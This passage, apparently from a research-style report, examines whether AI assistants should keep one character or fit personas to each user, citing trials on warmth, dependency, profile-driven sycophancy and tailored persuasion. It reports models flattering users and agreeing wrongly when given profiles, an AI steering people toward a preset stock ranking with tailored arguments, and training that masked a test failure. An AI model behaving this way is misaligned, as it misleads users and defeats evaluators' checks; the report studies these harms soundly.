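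This protection has a drawback for other users, and Kirk's results give a rough idea of how the benefit and drawback compare. If 23 people used a relationship-avoiding chatbot instead of a relationship-seeking one, about one fewer would show signs of growing dependency. The group would find the chatbot equally helpful but, on average, about 7 points out of 100 less engaging. Whether the protection justifies the lost engagement depends on how serious the dependency is, which the trial could not establish.

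Companies already make an exception for age. OpenAI has added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec and uses age prediction in most markets to identify them. The case for one character is therefore a case against varying the character among adults by psychological traits, which are harder to measure and more private than age.

### Stable values with an adaptable tone

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to keep the advantages of one character without giving every user the same tone. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, does this by giving each instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

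OpenAI explained in March 2026 what this means for a persona. Hard rules, such as the ban on helping someone make a bomb, stay in force whatever a user or developer wants. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can override only with an explicit instruction, so that the model doesn't drift from them to suit the mood of a conversation. Tone and style are at the lowest level, where context alone can change them. The model may become more casual without being asked if a user writes short, joking messages, but it should still correct a false rumour that the user seems to hope is true.

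The two aims can conflict. OpenAI's rule for one such case is that the model should be warm and polite but not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy and go against the user's interests. For example, if someone has written a weak short story, the model should reply kindly without calling the story excellent.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published by OpenAI, presents it as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company organized it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI removed much of the detailed guidance on style and added a section on how the model should use conversations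 and memories to understand what a user wants.

This probably leaves more room for tone to vary between users while the stated values stay the same. It also makes tone harder to check, because critics have fewer written rules to compare replies with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Balancing warmth and honesty often produces such cases.

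Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) attributes most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values into good actions. Anthropic therefore wants Claude's values to hold in all circumstances. Claude may adapt its tone, and it may take on another voice, as an actor does, when a user or developer has a legitimate reason to ask. But its underlying values and personality should stay the same, and Anthropic hopes Claude will return to its own identity if it temporarily loses hold of it.

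Both approaches assume that a developer can change tone without changing anything more important. The evidence on warmth makes this doubtful. The model in Kirk's trial became more sycophantic as it became more relationship-seeking, and GPT-4o-mini became less accurate when Shi and colleagues told it to be warm. These were older models, and newer ones may separate tone from honesty better. But even if a company's document says the model's values should be stable, the company has to test honesty at each level of warmth it offers.

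### Does training produce one character?

Both documents describe how the developer wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully match its document. Training may not produce the intended behaviour in every situation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of its models, so this is a developer's assessment of its own product.

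Researchers at Anthropic reported an example in May. They trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of their tests. Its score on that test improved, but its behaviour on separate audits did not. The training was risky because it hid the problem on that test without solving it. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably worked better, even though this material was very different from the test.

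If character training often works only in narrow contexts, people may experience a standard character differently even without personalization. The same default assistant could be frank about computer code and flattering about poetry, so two people who asked about different subjects would see different behavior. A company would have to repeat its tests across subjects as well as tones, because an assistant that stays honest in cheerful small talk may not stay honest in a cheerful conversation about a biopsy result.

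## Personas fitted to each user: benefits and risks

A company that finds one standard character too limiting could fit the persona to each user. It might match the assistant's personality to the user's, or give the model a stored user profile to adapt to. Either method is worthwhile only if people do better with a persona fitted to them than with the best single default.

### Does matching personalities help?

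Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, ran a large experiment that measured the quality of people's work as well as their opinions. They paired 1,258 Americans with AI partners based on GPT-4o to make advertisements for a real think tank. They measured each person's Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and prompted each AI to be high or low on each trait, chosen at random. The pairs worked for 40 minutes and made 7,266 ads, which 1,168 other people rated.

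Some combinations produced worse ads. The largest effect was for extraverts with a highly conscientious AI (−0.39 standard deviations), followed by conscientious people with an agreeable AI (−0.29) and neurotic people with a conscientious AI (−0.26). These figures compare people at opposite ends of each trait, so differences between typical users would be smaller.

This is direct evidence that b3, the interaction in the opening section's equation, is nonzero for an outcome that matters. It doesn't establish that different people need different personas, because conscientious AIs also led to worse text on average. Making every AI less conscientious might have helped introverts as well as extraverts, as in the first invented example.

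No simple matching rule fits the results. Extraverts wrote relatively better text with an extraverted AI, which suggests that similarity helps, but people high in openness wrote relatively better text with a conscientious one. Ju and Aral say that the effects were not fully predictable. A company would have to find good pairings by experiment, and might have to repeat the experiments for each kind of task and each new model. The participants also didn't learn until afterwards whether their partner was a human or an AI, and people may react differently to a partner they know is an AI.

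The researchers estimate that the largest pairing effect would change an ad's click-through rate by about 2.7%. They calculated this figure, rather than measuring it directly, by combining the effect on ad quality with a separate finding, from a field experiment on X, that better-rated text attracts more clicks.

Matching can also backfire. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a controversial topic with a GPT-5 model that was either extraverted or introverted. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted model less than extraverts did and were less satisfied with it. The researchers suggest that introverts may find it hard to keep a conversation going with a partner who is also reserved. Giving introverts an introverted assistant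 would probably have pleased them less than giving everyone the extraverted one.

*Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 150 people planned a trip with an assistant that expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level. People gave better ratings when the assistant's personality was closer to their own. But the medium assistant also got the best ratings overall, and since most people have middling scores on most traits, they would tend to be closest to that one. The apparent benefit of similarity may therefore partly reflect a general preference for the medium assistant. The earlier studies the paper reviews also had mixed results. In one, people preferred a character whose personality complemented theirs, and in another, matching a health assistant to the user had no significant benefit.

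Other studies find that personalization affects how people feel about a product more readily than what they do with it. In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), fitting a message to the recipient's personality did not detectably improve ratings of that message, but people who received a higher share of fitted messages rated them as more appropriate and reported less negative emotion. In *Vibe Interventions* (2026), people felt more ownership of a behaviour-change app when an AI had built it around their interests (0.42 standard deviations), but no outcome remained significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. By contrast, *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that writing suggestions based on passages a person had highlighted reduced their sense of autonomy and ownership.

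### Autistic and disabled users

The case for fitting personas to users is stronger when the default style serves them poorly. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) describes research in which neurodivergent people, such as autistic people, often found a model's default answers too neurotypical. Some got around this by writing their preferences and neurotype into the system prompt, which takes effort that other users don't have to make.

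It is less clear what default would suit autistic users better. In interviews for *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic participants favoured concise, unambiguous answers with bullet points and a warm tone, but autistic workers in an earlier study valued a model's neutral tone. A company that switched to a cool persona whenever someone mentioned autism would please some users and disappoint others. Concise, unambiguous and clearly structured answers might also suit many users who aren't autistic.

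Some of the benefits don't require fitting the persona to the user. *NeuroBridge* (2025) cites a study in which autistic people preferred language models to colleagues for help with communication at work, because the models were more available, neutral and private. An ordinary assistant already offers availability and perhaps neutrality.

Some communication aids need to be fitted closely to their user. *I, Robot?* (2025) is an account by Tobi, a researcher with a speech disability, of using a model trained on Tobi's own conversations and writing. The model is instructed to complete Tobi's messages in Tobi's usual vocabulary and humour without introducing new ideas. A standard character would defeat the purpose, because the words are supposed to be Tobi's. But this is one person's experience with a tool that speaks for its user. An assistant meant to advise its user would do so poorly if it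 always continued the user's thoughts in the user's own style.

### How stored facts lead to sycophancy

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, express personalization as one more condition on a language model's choice of the next word:

ordinary model: p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

personalized model: p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Here wₜ is the next word, the earlier w's are the text so far, and Uᵢ represents the user. In many products, Uᵢ is a paragraph about the user that the company places in the prompt. Suppose the paragraph says that Dana thinks her sister is selfish, and Dana asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's birthday. Because that opinion is now part of the text the model is continuing, the reply is more likely to side with Dana.

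Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a short memory profile drawn from those conversations. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong.

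| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. If so, a company could reduce the problem by changing how it tells the model to use a profile. Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the user, since Gemini and Llama became more agreeable even after long conversations with no personal information.

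The students also rated explanations of political topics by two of the models. The explanations moved closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views accurately. A better profile could therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Meta, compared the effect of a user's own profile with that of a different user's. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular fictional user, and counted agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised the failure rate by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a different user's profile changed it little. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o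 Mini. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points.

These messages were a stress test, so the figures don't indicate how often models wrongly agree with real users. The differences between models are more informative, and suggest that a company can use profiles without a large increase in sycophancy, at least of the kind this test measured.

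Results for a similar model can look much worse on another test. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models from 0 to 100 on how well they resisted sycophancy. GPT-5.4's score fell from 76 to 10 when it was given a user profile. Part of this test penalizes any drift from a general answer towards the user's preferences, so it may count some harmless adaptation as sycophancy. But when the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides, which suggests that the models were mostly returning the user's preference as advice on that test.

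Profiles can also reduce accuracy on questions that have nothing to do with the user. Wang and colleagues report losses of up to 4.3% on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. Memory can lead to another error, which *OP-Bench* (2026) calls memory-level sycophancy. If a user says "You agreed last month that I should quit", the assistant may agree even though its memory contains no such conversation.

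### Preference traps

A preference trap exists when the people who most want a persona are the ones who do worst with it. In the second invented example from the opening section, people average 69 correct decisions when everyone gets the same persona, whichever persona it is. If strong anthropomorphizers choose the warm persona, they get 60 right, and if the others choose the cool one, they get 72. The average falls to 66, so letting people choose is worse than either default.

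The evidence for such traps is indirect. In Kim's study, adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot reported more stress and anxiety, but nobody tested whether it served them worse. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Someone who chose an assistant by how persuasive it seemed would therefore tend to pick the one least likely to change their mind, though changing one's mind isn't always an improvement.

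People may also fail to notice that a persona is making their work worse. Ju and Aral used a language model to analyse chats from their three worst combinations. In each, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more. But no combination had a reliable effect on how people rated the teamwork. A system that learned from those ratings would have had little basis for avoiding the bad combinations, as would a user who chose a persona by how the teamwork felt.

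### Using a profile against the user

A profile that records a user's loneliness could help or harm them, depending on what the company is trying to achieve. An assistant could use it to suggest ways to meet people, but the company could also use it to identify them as someone who will keep paying for an AI companion that says it misses them.

Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that personalization helps a company retain users by making it harder to switch to a competitor. A user who has spent a year teaching an assistant about their life would have to start again elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues likewise warned in 2024 that companies could profit from dependency, as social media companies do when they maximize time on their platforms. These arguments concern incentives and are not evidence that a company has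 targeted lonely users.

There is experimental evidence that an AI can use personal information to steer people. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The stocks were about equally good investments, and the researchers had decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for, whatever the participant thought. The AI matched its style to some participants' personalities, tailored its arguments to other participants' values and circumstances, and did both or neither for the rest.

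Matching the style didn't reliably change people's rankings. Tailoring the arguments raised the share who reconsidered from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved rankings towards the AI's. Participants who received tailored arguments said they felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as significantly more trustworthy, correct or likeable. Satisfaction surveys could therefore miss this kind of steering. An exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were more susceptible, which would make a record of someone's inexperience useful to a dishonest adviser.

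Rahman and colleagues point out that ChatGPT gained a feature in June 2026 that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". An assistant can now hold the kind of information that made the arguments in their experiment more effective, though nothing in the experiment suggests that this product promotes a hidden recommendation.

Tailored arguments don't always work better than generic ones. Rahman's team cites studies in which political messages tailored to a person's demographics and politics were no more persuasive than untargeted messages. Personal circumstances may matter more in finance because they are relevant to the decision. A young person with a steady income can take more risk, so an argument that mentions this may be sounder as well as more persuasive.

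### Stereotypes in place of the person

When a system knows little about someone, it may assume they are typical of their group. Suppose a 68-year-old woman asks how to get fitter, and her profile contains her age and sex. The model might suggest walking and gentle yoga and leave out weight training, which she would have enjoyed. She can't object to the omission if she doesn't know about it.

Wang and colleagues measured such omissions by combining 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. They pooled the options the models suggested for each request, then identified which would be useful to each user, so leaving out unsuitable options didn't count as an omission. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a profile, but only 34% with one. The models left out different options depending on the user's gender, age and physical health.

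The researchers also tried prompting models to consider whether the profile was relevant before answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal references from 16% to 91%. But when GPT-5.4-mini had both a profile and stored memories, the same step raised its share of useful options only from 39% to 45%, compared with 87% when it had neither. A company using this remedy might think it had solved the problem because the visible signs of the profile would disappear, even though most of the narrowing would remain.

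Labels such as "autistic" carry the same risk. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) cites research finding that models asked to write from an autistic perspective tend to produce stereotypes about deficits. They leave out the frustration, dark humour and criticism of institutions found in autistic people's own writing. This research concerns imitation, not advice, but a model that relies on the same stereotypes to predict what an autistic user wants could be wrong. Even a generalization that is accurate for the group as a whole would be wrong for many of its members.

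### Privacy and millions of versions

Fitting a persona to psychological traits requires information that many people would hesitate to give a company. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked participants about their life events, hobbies and personal circumstances and gave them several psychological questionnaires. The survey took a median of 26 minutes. A company could instead infer the same traits from conversations, but users would then know less about what it had concluded about them. In either case, a data breach could expose users' insecurities.

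Individual profiles are also hard to audit. Without a profile, the models in the Meta study wrongly agreed with users in roughly 22% of cases. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 600 test messages with the profile and 600 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 7 percentage points for one user. Testing a million users would take about 1.2 billion messages, and the company would have to repeat the test as the profiles changed. Using the same messages in both conditions would reduce the number, but not enough to make testing everyone practical.

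Testing a sample of profiles, like testing a sample of persona settings, could miss harm that arises only from an unusual combination, such as a recent bereavement, a strong belief in the paranormal and a preference for never being contradicted. Tolety and colleagues add that sycophancy is hardest to detect in subjective conversations, where the reply can't be compared with a correct answer. A profile is also likely to matter most in these conversations.

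### Personalization within bounds

Most current proposals to limit personalization resemble a framework from the Oxford Internet Institute. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in a preprint, *Personalisation within bounds*, and developed it in their 2024 paper. Hannah Rose Kirk, the lead author, also led the later trial of relationship-seeking AI.

The 2024 paper describes many benefits and risks as closely linked. Knowing the user can make an assistant more useful but may also encourage dependency. An assistant that seems more empathetic may lead people to reveal more than they should. Adapting to someone's values shows respect for them but can reinforce their biases. The paper therefore proposes three levels of control, rather than a ban on personalization or unlimited freedom to personalize. No level can permit what a higher one forbids.

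| Who decides | What they decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | What no model may produce for anyone | Incitement to genocide |
| The company | What to allow among legal but risky or disputed uses | Whether a model may adopt far-left or far-right values |
| The user | Everything that remains | Reading level, style and what the model remembers |

The framework fits the common intuition that a user should be free to have a cheerful assistant but not a racist one. Kirk and colleagues leave style to the user because it creates few risks to others. But the main concern about a warm persona is the risk to the user, who may become dependent on a flattering companion. The researchers recognize that people might not endorse the results of personalization on reflection, but their levels don't specify who should act when a user's own choice harms them.

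Later work has supported parts of the framework and questioned others. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) repeats the concern that the benefits may go mainly to people with technical skills, who know how to get what they want from a model. Tolety and colleagues argue that when a question has a verifiable answer, only the style of the response should vary. They offer no equally clear rule for subjective questions, and ask whether agreeing with a harmless opinion is sycophantic at all.

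Akbulut and colleagues tested some of the feared harms. They had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the condition, the AI had either no personal information, summaries of the earlier conversations, or a description of the person based on the long survey. Personalization did not significantly increase how close people felt to the AI or how readily they accepted its impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. Closeness depended more on repeated use. This agrees with the earlier four-week trial, in which memory had little effect on attachment.

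The results are reassuring about ordinary memory, but less reassuring about a persona designed to appeal to one person. After a pilot, the researchers had instructed all versions of the AI not to escalate the emotional content of conversations, so the trial tested personalization with a safeguard. They also designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, but smaller effects could matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Personalization did affect some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information.

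### Can tone change while the content stays the same?

Like the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, the bounded approach depends on being able to vary an assistant's tone without varying what it tells people. This is easy in principle. For example, "The second figure is wrong" and "This is a strong draft, but do check the second figure, which is wrong" contain the same correction. But a model that has only been told how friendly to be could give either of those replies, or it could say "This is a strong draft, and the figures really help", which leaves the correction out.

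Tone could cause harm by making users more willing to accept the same advice or by changing the advice itself. In the stock-ranking experiment, which kept the recommendation and evidence the same, a matched style had no reliable effect on decisions. The experiment had only 240 participants, so it could have missed a small effect, but it showed no sign that a well-matched tone is powerfully persuasive.

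The same experiment suggests that the line between tone and content should be strict. The tailored arguments used the same evidence as the generic ones and differed only in framing and emphasis, yet they changed many people's rankings. A company might treat emphasis as a matter of style, and two users could then receive the same facts about an investment but reach different conclusions, each suited to what the company knew about them.

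It is harder to keep a model's content fixed when its tone changes. Training for warmth made several models less accurate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found one way a request for a pleasant manner can turn into a request for agreement. They asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

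The researchers then used criteria for 20 such qualities to train versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, towards each quality or its opposite. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9% in the versions trained towards the quality and 36.9% in the others, and it was higher in the first group for all 20 qualities. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points. The researchers had picked these qualities because they expected them to cause problems. When they chose 20 qualities at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. A company could therefore probably train for some traits safely, but it can't tell which ones by how harmless they sound.

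A company might remove part of the problem by defining supportiveness in the model's instructions as acknowledging the user's feelings while still correcting their mistakes. To check, it could test every tone on the same questions and compare the share of correct answers, the share of false claims the model corrects, and the options and warnings it includes. The company would need to decide in advance how large a decline it could accept, then use enough questions to rule out a larger one.

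## Ways to vary a persona, from user choice to automatic inference

A company that has tested several tones still needs a way to choose one for each conversation. Users can choose for themselves, or the company can choose for them based on their answers to questions, their past messages or their age. The assistant can also change its tone with the task and treat all users alike.

| Design | What goes in | What changes | Where it fails |
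|---|---|---|---|
| Presets and sliders | The user's own choice | Tone, warmth and formatting | Many people never choose, and others choose what they enjoy over what helps them |
| Questionnaire at the start | Answers about traits, beliefs or preferences | The persona the user starts with | Weak predictions and outdated answers |
| Inference from conversation | Messages, memories and connected apps | Tone, and often content too | Wrong guesses that the user can't see |
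| Protective tiers | Age or signs of distress | Warmth, available features, reminders and referrals | Missed cases, and restrictions on people who don't need them |
| One persona that adapts to the task | The request itself | Tone for that request | Misread or mixed requests |

Any of these designs can keep the same honesty and safety rules for every persona. The simplest way is to limit the options to tones the company has already tested and let these rules override the tone. A questionnaire answer could then switch the assistant from warm to plain, but it couldn't stop the assistant from correcting a mistake. Free-text instructions and inferred profiles are harder to control because they add untested wording to the prompt.

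### Presets and sliders

ChatGPT's menu lets users keep the default "Base style and tone" or pick one of six other personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says that the choice doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. Users can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists to more, less or default. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) dates these controls to December 2025, and *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* (Komando, 2026) describes the same menu in October 2026.

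Seven base styles and four controls with three positions each give 7 × 3⁴ = 567 combinations. Emojis and headers probably have little effect on honesty, so OpenAI could focus its testing on the 7 × 3² = 63 combinations of style, warmth and enthusiasm, which is a manageable number.

OpenAI's own examples show why such tests matter. Its *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that turning warmth down should not make a reply shorter or less complete. Yet of its two sample replies about preparing for a job interview, only the cool one mentions researching the company and confirming the logistics. The personalities also differ in substance. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Professional reply says they probably are, while the Efficient reply says nobody can tell without more data. These are short illustrations, not test results, and two replies in the same tone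 might differ as much.

Komando tells readers that the controls change ChatGPT's tone and not its accuracy, but the experiments on warmth give reason to check.

A user's choice may also have less effect than they expect. OpenAI says that saved memories and custom instructions can override or weaken a personality. Someone who picks the Candid personality could still get gentle feedback because they asked ChatGPT a year ago to be encouraging. When ChatGPT drafts an email or writes code, it writes to suit the task and the user's instructions, which may not match the chosen personality.

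Anthropic is moving away from presets. Claude users can write instructions that apply to all their conversations, and separate ones for a particular project, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains. *Styles are moving to skills* announces the removal of the Concise, Explanatory and Formal presets from Claude's styles menu. Anthropic will convert styles that users wrote into "skills", and users will have to enable each one and then type a command to apply it. Users who miss the notice will therefore return to the default persona without choosing it.

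Google relies mostly on users' written instructions. Users can create "Gems", versions of Gemini customized for particular tasks. In September 2026, Google extended custom instructions from Google Docs to Gemini in Gmail, Drive, Chat, Sheets and Slides (Google, *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). In July, Pal (2026) reported in *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* that Google had also tested sliders for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of Gemini's speech.

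In October 2025, Microsoft announced Real Talk, an optional conversation style for its Copilot assistant that challenged users' assumptions, and Mico, an animated character for voice conversations (Microsoft, 2025). By March 2026, Microsoft had removed Real Talk. It told Windows Latest (2026) that Real Talk had always been an experiment and that it would build what it had learned into Copilot more broadly. Users who liked Real Talk lost it, but the broader change may benefit more people than an optional mode would, because users who want validation are unlikely to switch on a mode that challenges them.

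xAI's Grok has concise, formal and Socratic presets as well as custom instructions. Coursera also lists animated companions with their own personalities, named Ani, Rudi and Valentine. Choosing a companion is a much bigger step than turning up a warmth slider, since it also changes what kind of relationship the product offers.

### How many people change the default?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published the share of users who change their assistant's tone. Komando writes that most people have never opened ChatGPT's settings, but this claim isn't based on measurement.

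Figures for other settings suggest that the share is small. The usability researcher Jared Spool reported in 2011 that fewer than 5% of several hundred Microsoft Word users had changed any setting. ChatGPT offers a closer comparison. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% since the launch of GPT-5. Free users previously had to ask for such a model, but GPT-5 could switch to one automatically. People may care more about an assistant's tone than about which model answers, so neither figure can be assumed to apply to personas.

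The default therefore reaches far more people than any alternative. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If 5% of them changed the persona, 1.14 billion would still have the default. If each person in that 5% gained 10 points on some measure of how well the assistant serves them, the average across all users would rise by 0.5 points. Improving the default by one point for the other 95% would raise the average by 0.95 points, almost twice as much.

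People who do use the menu also depend on the default, because "less warm" means less warm than the default. When OpenAI changes the default, the other settings may shift too. *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes a June 2026 update that made ChatGPT's default model more conversational. A user who had asked for less warmth before the update might have needed to ask again after it.

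A company could make everyone choose a tone at sign-up. More people would then get the tone they prefer, but new users would have to choose before knowing how any of the personas behave. More people would also fall into preference traps.

### A questionnaire, and how often it would be wrong

The company can instead use a questionnaire to choose each user's persona. Suppose the questionnaire measures a trait that correlates 0.4 with how humanlike users will find its chatbot, as the desire to connect did among Replika users. The company gives a less warm persona to the fifth of users who score highest on this trait, hoping to reach the fifth who will anthropomorphize the chatbot most.

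The share of correct flags follows from four steps, assuming that both scores have normal distributions:

1. Put both scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The top fifth on either then starts at 0.84.
2. Among people with a trait score of x, anthropomorphism averages 0.4x, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²) = 0.917.
3. The chance that such a person is in the top fifth on anthropomorphism is 1 − Φ((0.84 − 0.4x) ÷ 0.917), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value.
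4. Average this chance over everyone with a trait score above 0.84.

The chance is 29% for someone who only just qualifies for a flag, and 48% for someone with a trait score of 2. The average for the flagged group is 38%. For 1,000 users, this gives the following numbers.

| | Top fifth on anthropomorphism | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 76 | 124 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 124 | 676 | 800 |
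| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The questionnaire finds almost twice as many strong anthropomorphizers as flagging 200 people at random, which would find 40. It still misses 124 of them, and 124 people outside the target group get the cooler persona. Across the correlation's 95% range, about 0.19 to 0.57, between 28% and 48% of the flags would be correct.

Whether this is good enough depends on B, the benefit of a cooler persona to a strong anthropomorphizer, and C, its harm to anyone else. Compared with giving everyone the warm persona, flagging has a net benefit of 76B − 124C, which is positive only if B is more than about 1.6 times C. In the second invented example from the opening section, strong anthropomorphizers make six more correct decisions with a cool persona and the others make six fewer, so B equals C and the company should leave the questionnaire out.

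When B is more than about 5.5 times C, the questionnaire is again the wrong choice because it misses too many people. Giving everyone the cool persona then has a higher net benefit, 200B − 800C. The questionnaire is therefore the best of the three policies only when B is between roughly 1.6 and 5.5 times C. If the danger is severe dependence and the drawback is a slightly duller conversation, the ratio could easily be above 5.5, and a cooler default would be better.

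A questionnaire that finds strong anthropomorphizers may still miss the people whom a warm persona harms. Suppose anthropomorphism correlates 0.4 with that harm, and the trait is related to harm only through anthropomorphism. The correlation between trait and harm is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. By the same calculation, about 27% of flagged users would be in the top fifth for harm, compared with 20% of users picked at random. The 0.4 correlation between anthropomorphism and harm is invented, since none of the studies described here measured it. If the true value is lower, the questionnaire is nearly useless for protecting people.

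A few questions could still be worthwhile if the company used the answers more cautiously. It could show flagged users the tone menu and explain the settings, without changing any itself. A false alarm would then take up only a few seconds of a user's time. Questions about preferences, such as whether a user wants criticism before praise, also avoid having to predict one thing from another, though they reveal only what people want, not what is good for them.

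### Inference from conversation

Major assistants already use past conversations to tailor their answers. Google's *Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini can draw on earlier chats and on apps such as Gmail, Photos and YouTube if the user allows it. Microsoft (2025) notified customers that Copilot for business would personalize its replies based on chat history and let users manage what it remembers. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that carry out continuing tasks inside ChatGPT, combine inference with choice. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2026, they learn what matters to the user. The user can also customize the dot's appearance and name it, as Voorhees (2026) did in *OpenAI's Dots*, calling his Puck.

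These descriptions concern interests, tasks and working habits, and none mentions a score for loneliness or anthropomorphic tendency. Copilot's Real Talk seems to have come closer to adapting its character to the user. It drew heavily on memory, and a Windows Latest reviewer who read its visible reasoning found it inferring what kind of person he was before it answered. Each conversation also had a "depth" setting, such as "standard" or "compressed", which Microsoft declined to explain. Users can hardly correct a judgement about themselves if they don't know what the options mean.

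The assistant's current persona also affects the messages used to infer what the user wants, a problem that a questionnaire at sign-up avoids. For example, a user might naturally write with a warmth of 4 out of 10 but move halfway toward the assistant's level. If the assistant copies the warmth of the user's messages, both settle at 4, whatever level the assistant started from. If it is always one point warmer than the messages, perhaps because warm replies get better ratings, it settles at 6 and the user at 5. The user would then be writing more warmly than they naturally do, and the company's data would make the assistant seem to suit them.

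The same feedback could distort a measure of dependence. Users will confide more in a persona that invites them to, and a system could misclassify this as a lasting need for closeness. One remedy is to limit what the inference can change, for instance by letting it adjust formality and length but leaving warmth to the user. Profiles can also make models more sycophantic, so even a limited version needs testing with realistic profiles.

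Users need a way to see what the system has inferred about them and to use it without those inferences. Google says Gemini will try to show which personal information it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat now ignores memories, custom instructions and plugins unless the user chooses otherwise before the first message, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026). A user can therefore ask the same question with and without their profile and compare the answers.

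Temporary chats also show how a fixed core can work alongside personalization. In rare high-risk situations, OpenAI's safety systems may use limited context from earlier conversations even in a temporary chat. This protection stays on when the user switches off the personal tone. The drawback is that the chat may not be completely separate from the user's history, even if the user believes it is.

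### Protection by age and by signs of distress

Age is the most common basis for protective tiers. Google offers Personal Intelligence only to adults and also excludes under-18s from saved preferences (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). People with personal accounts can use Gems from age 13, or from the applicable age in their country (*Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps*). These limits restrict features and don't set the assistant's warmth, but a company could also use age to assign a less relationship-seeking persona.

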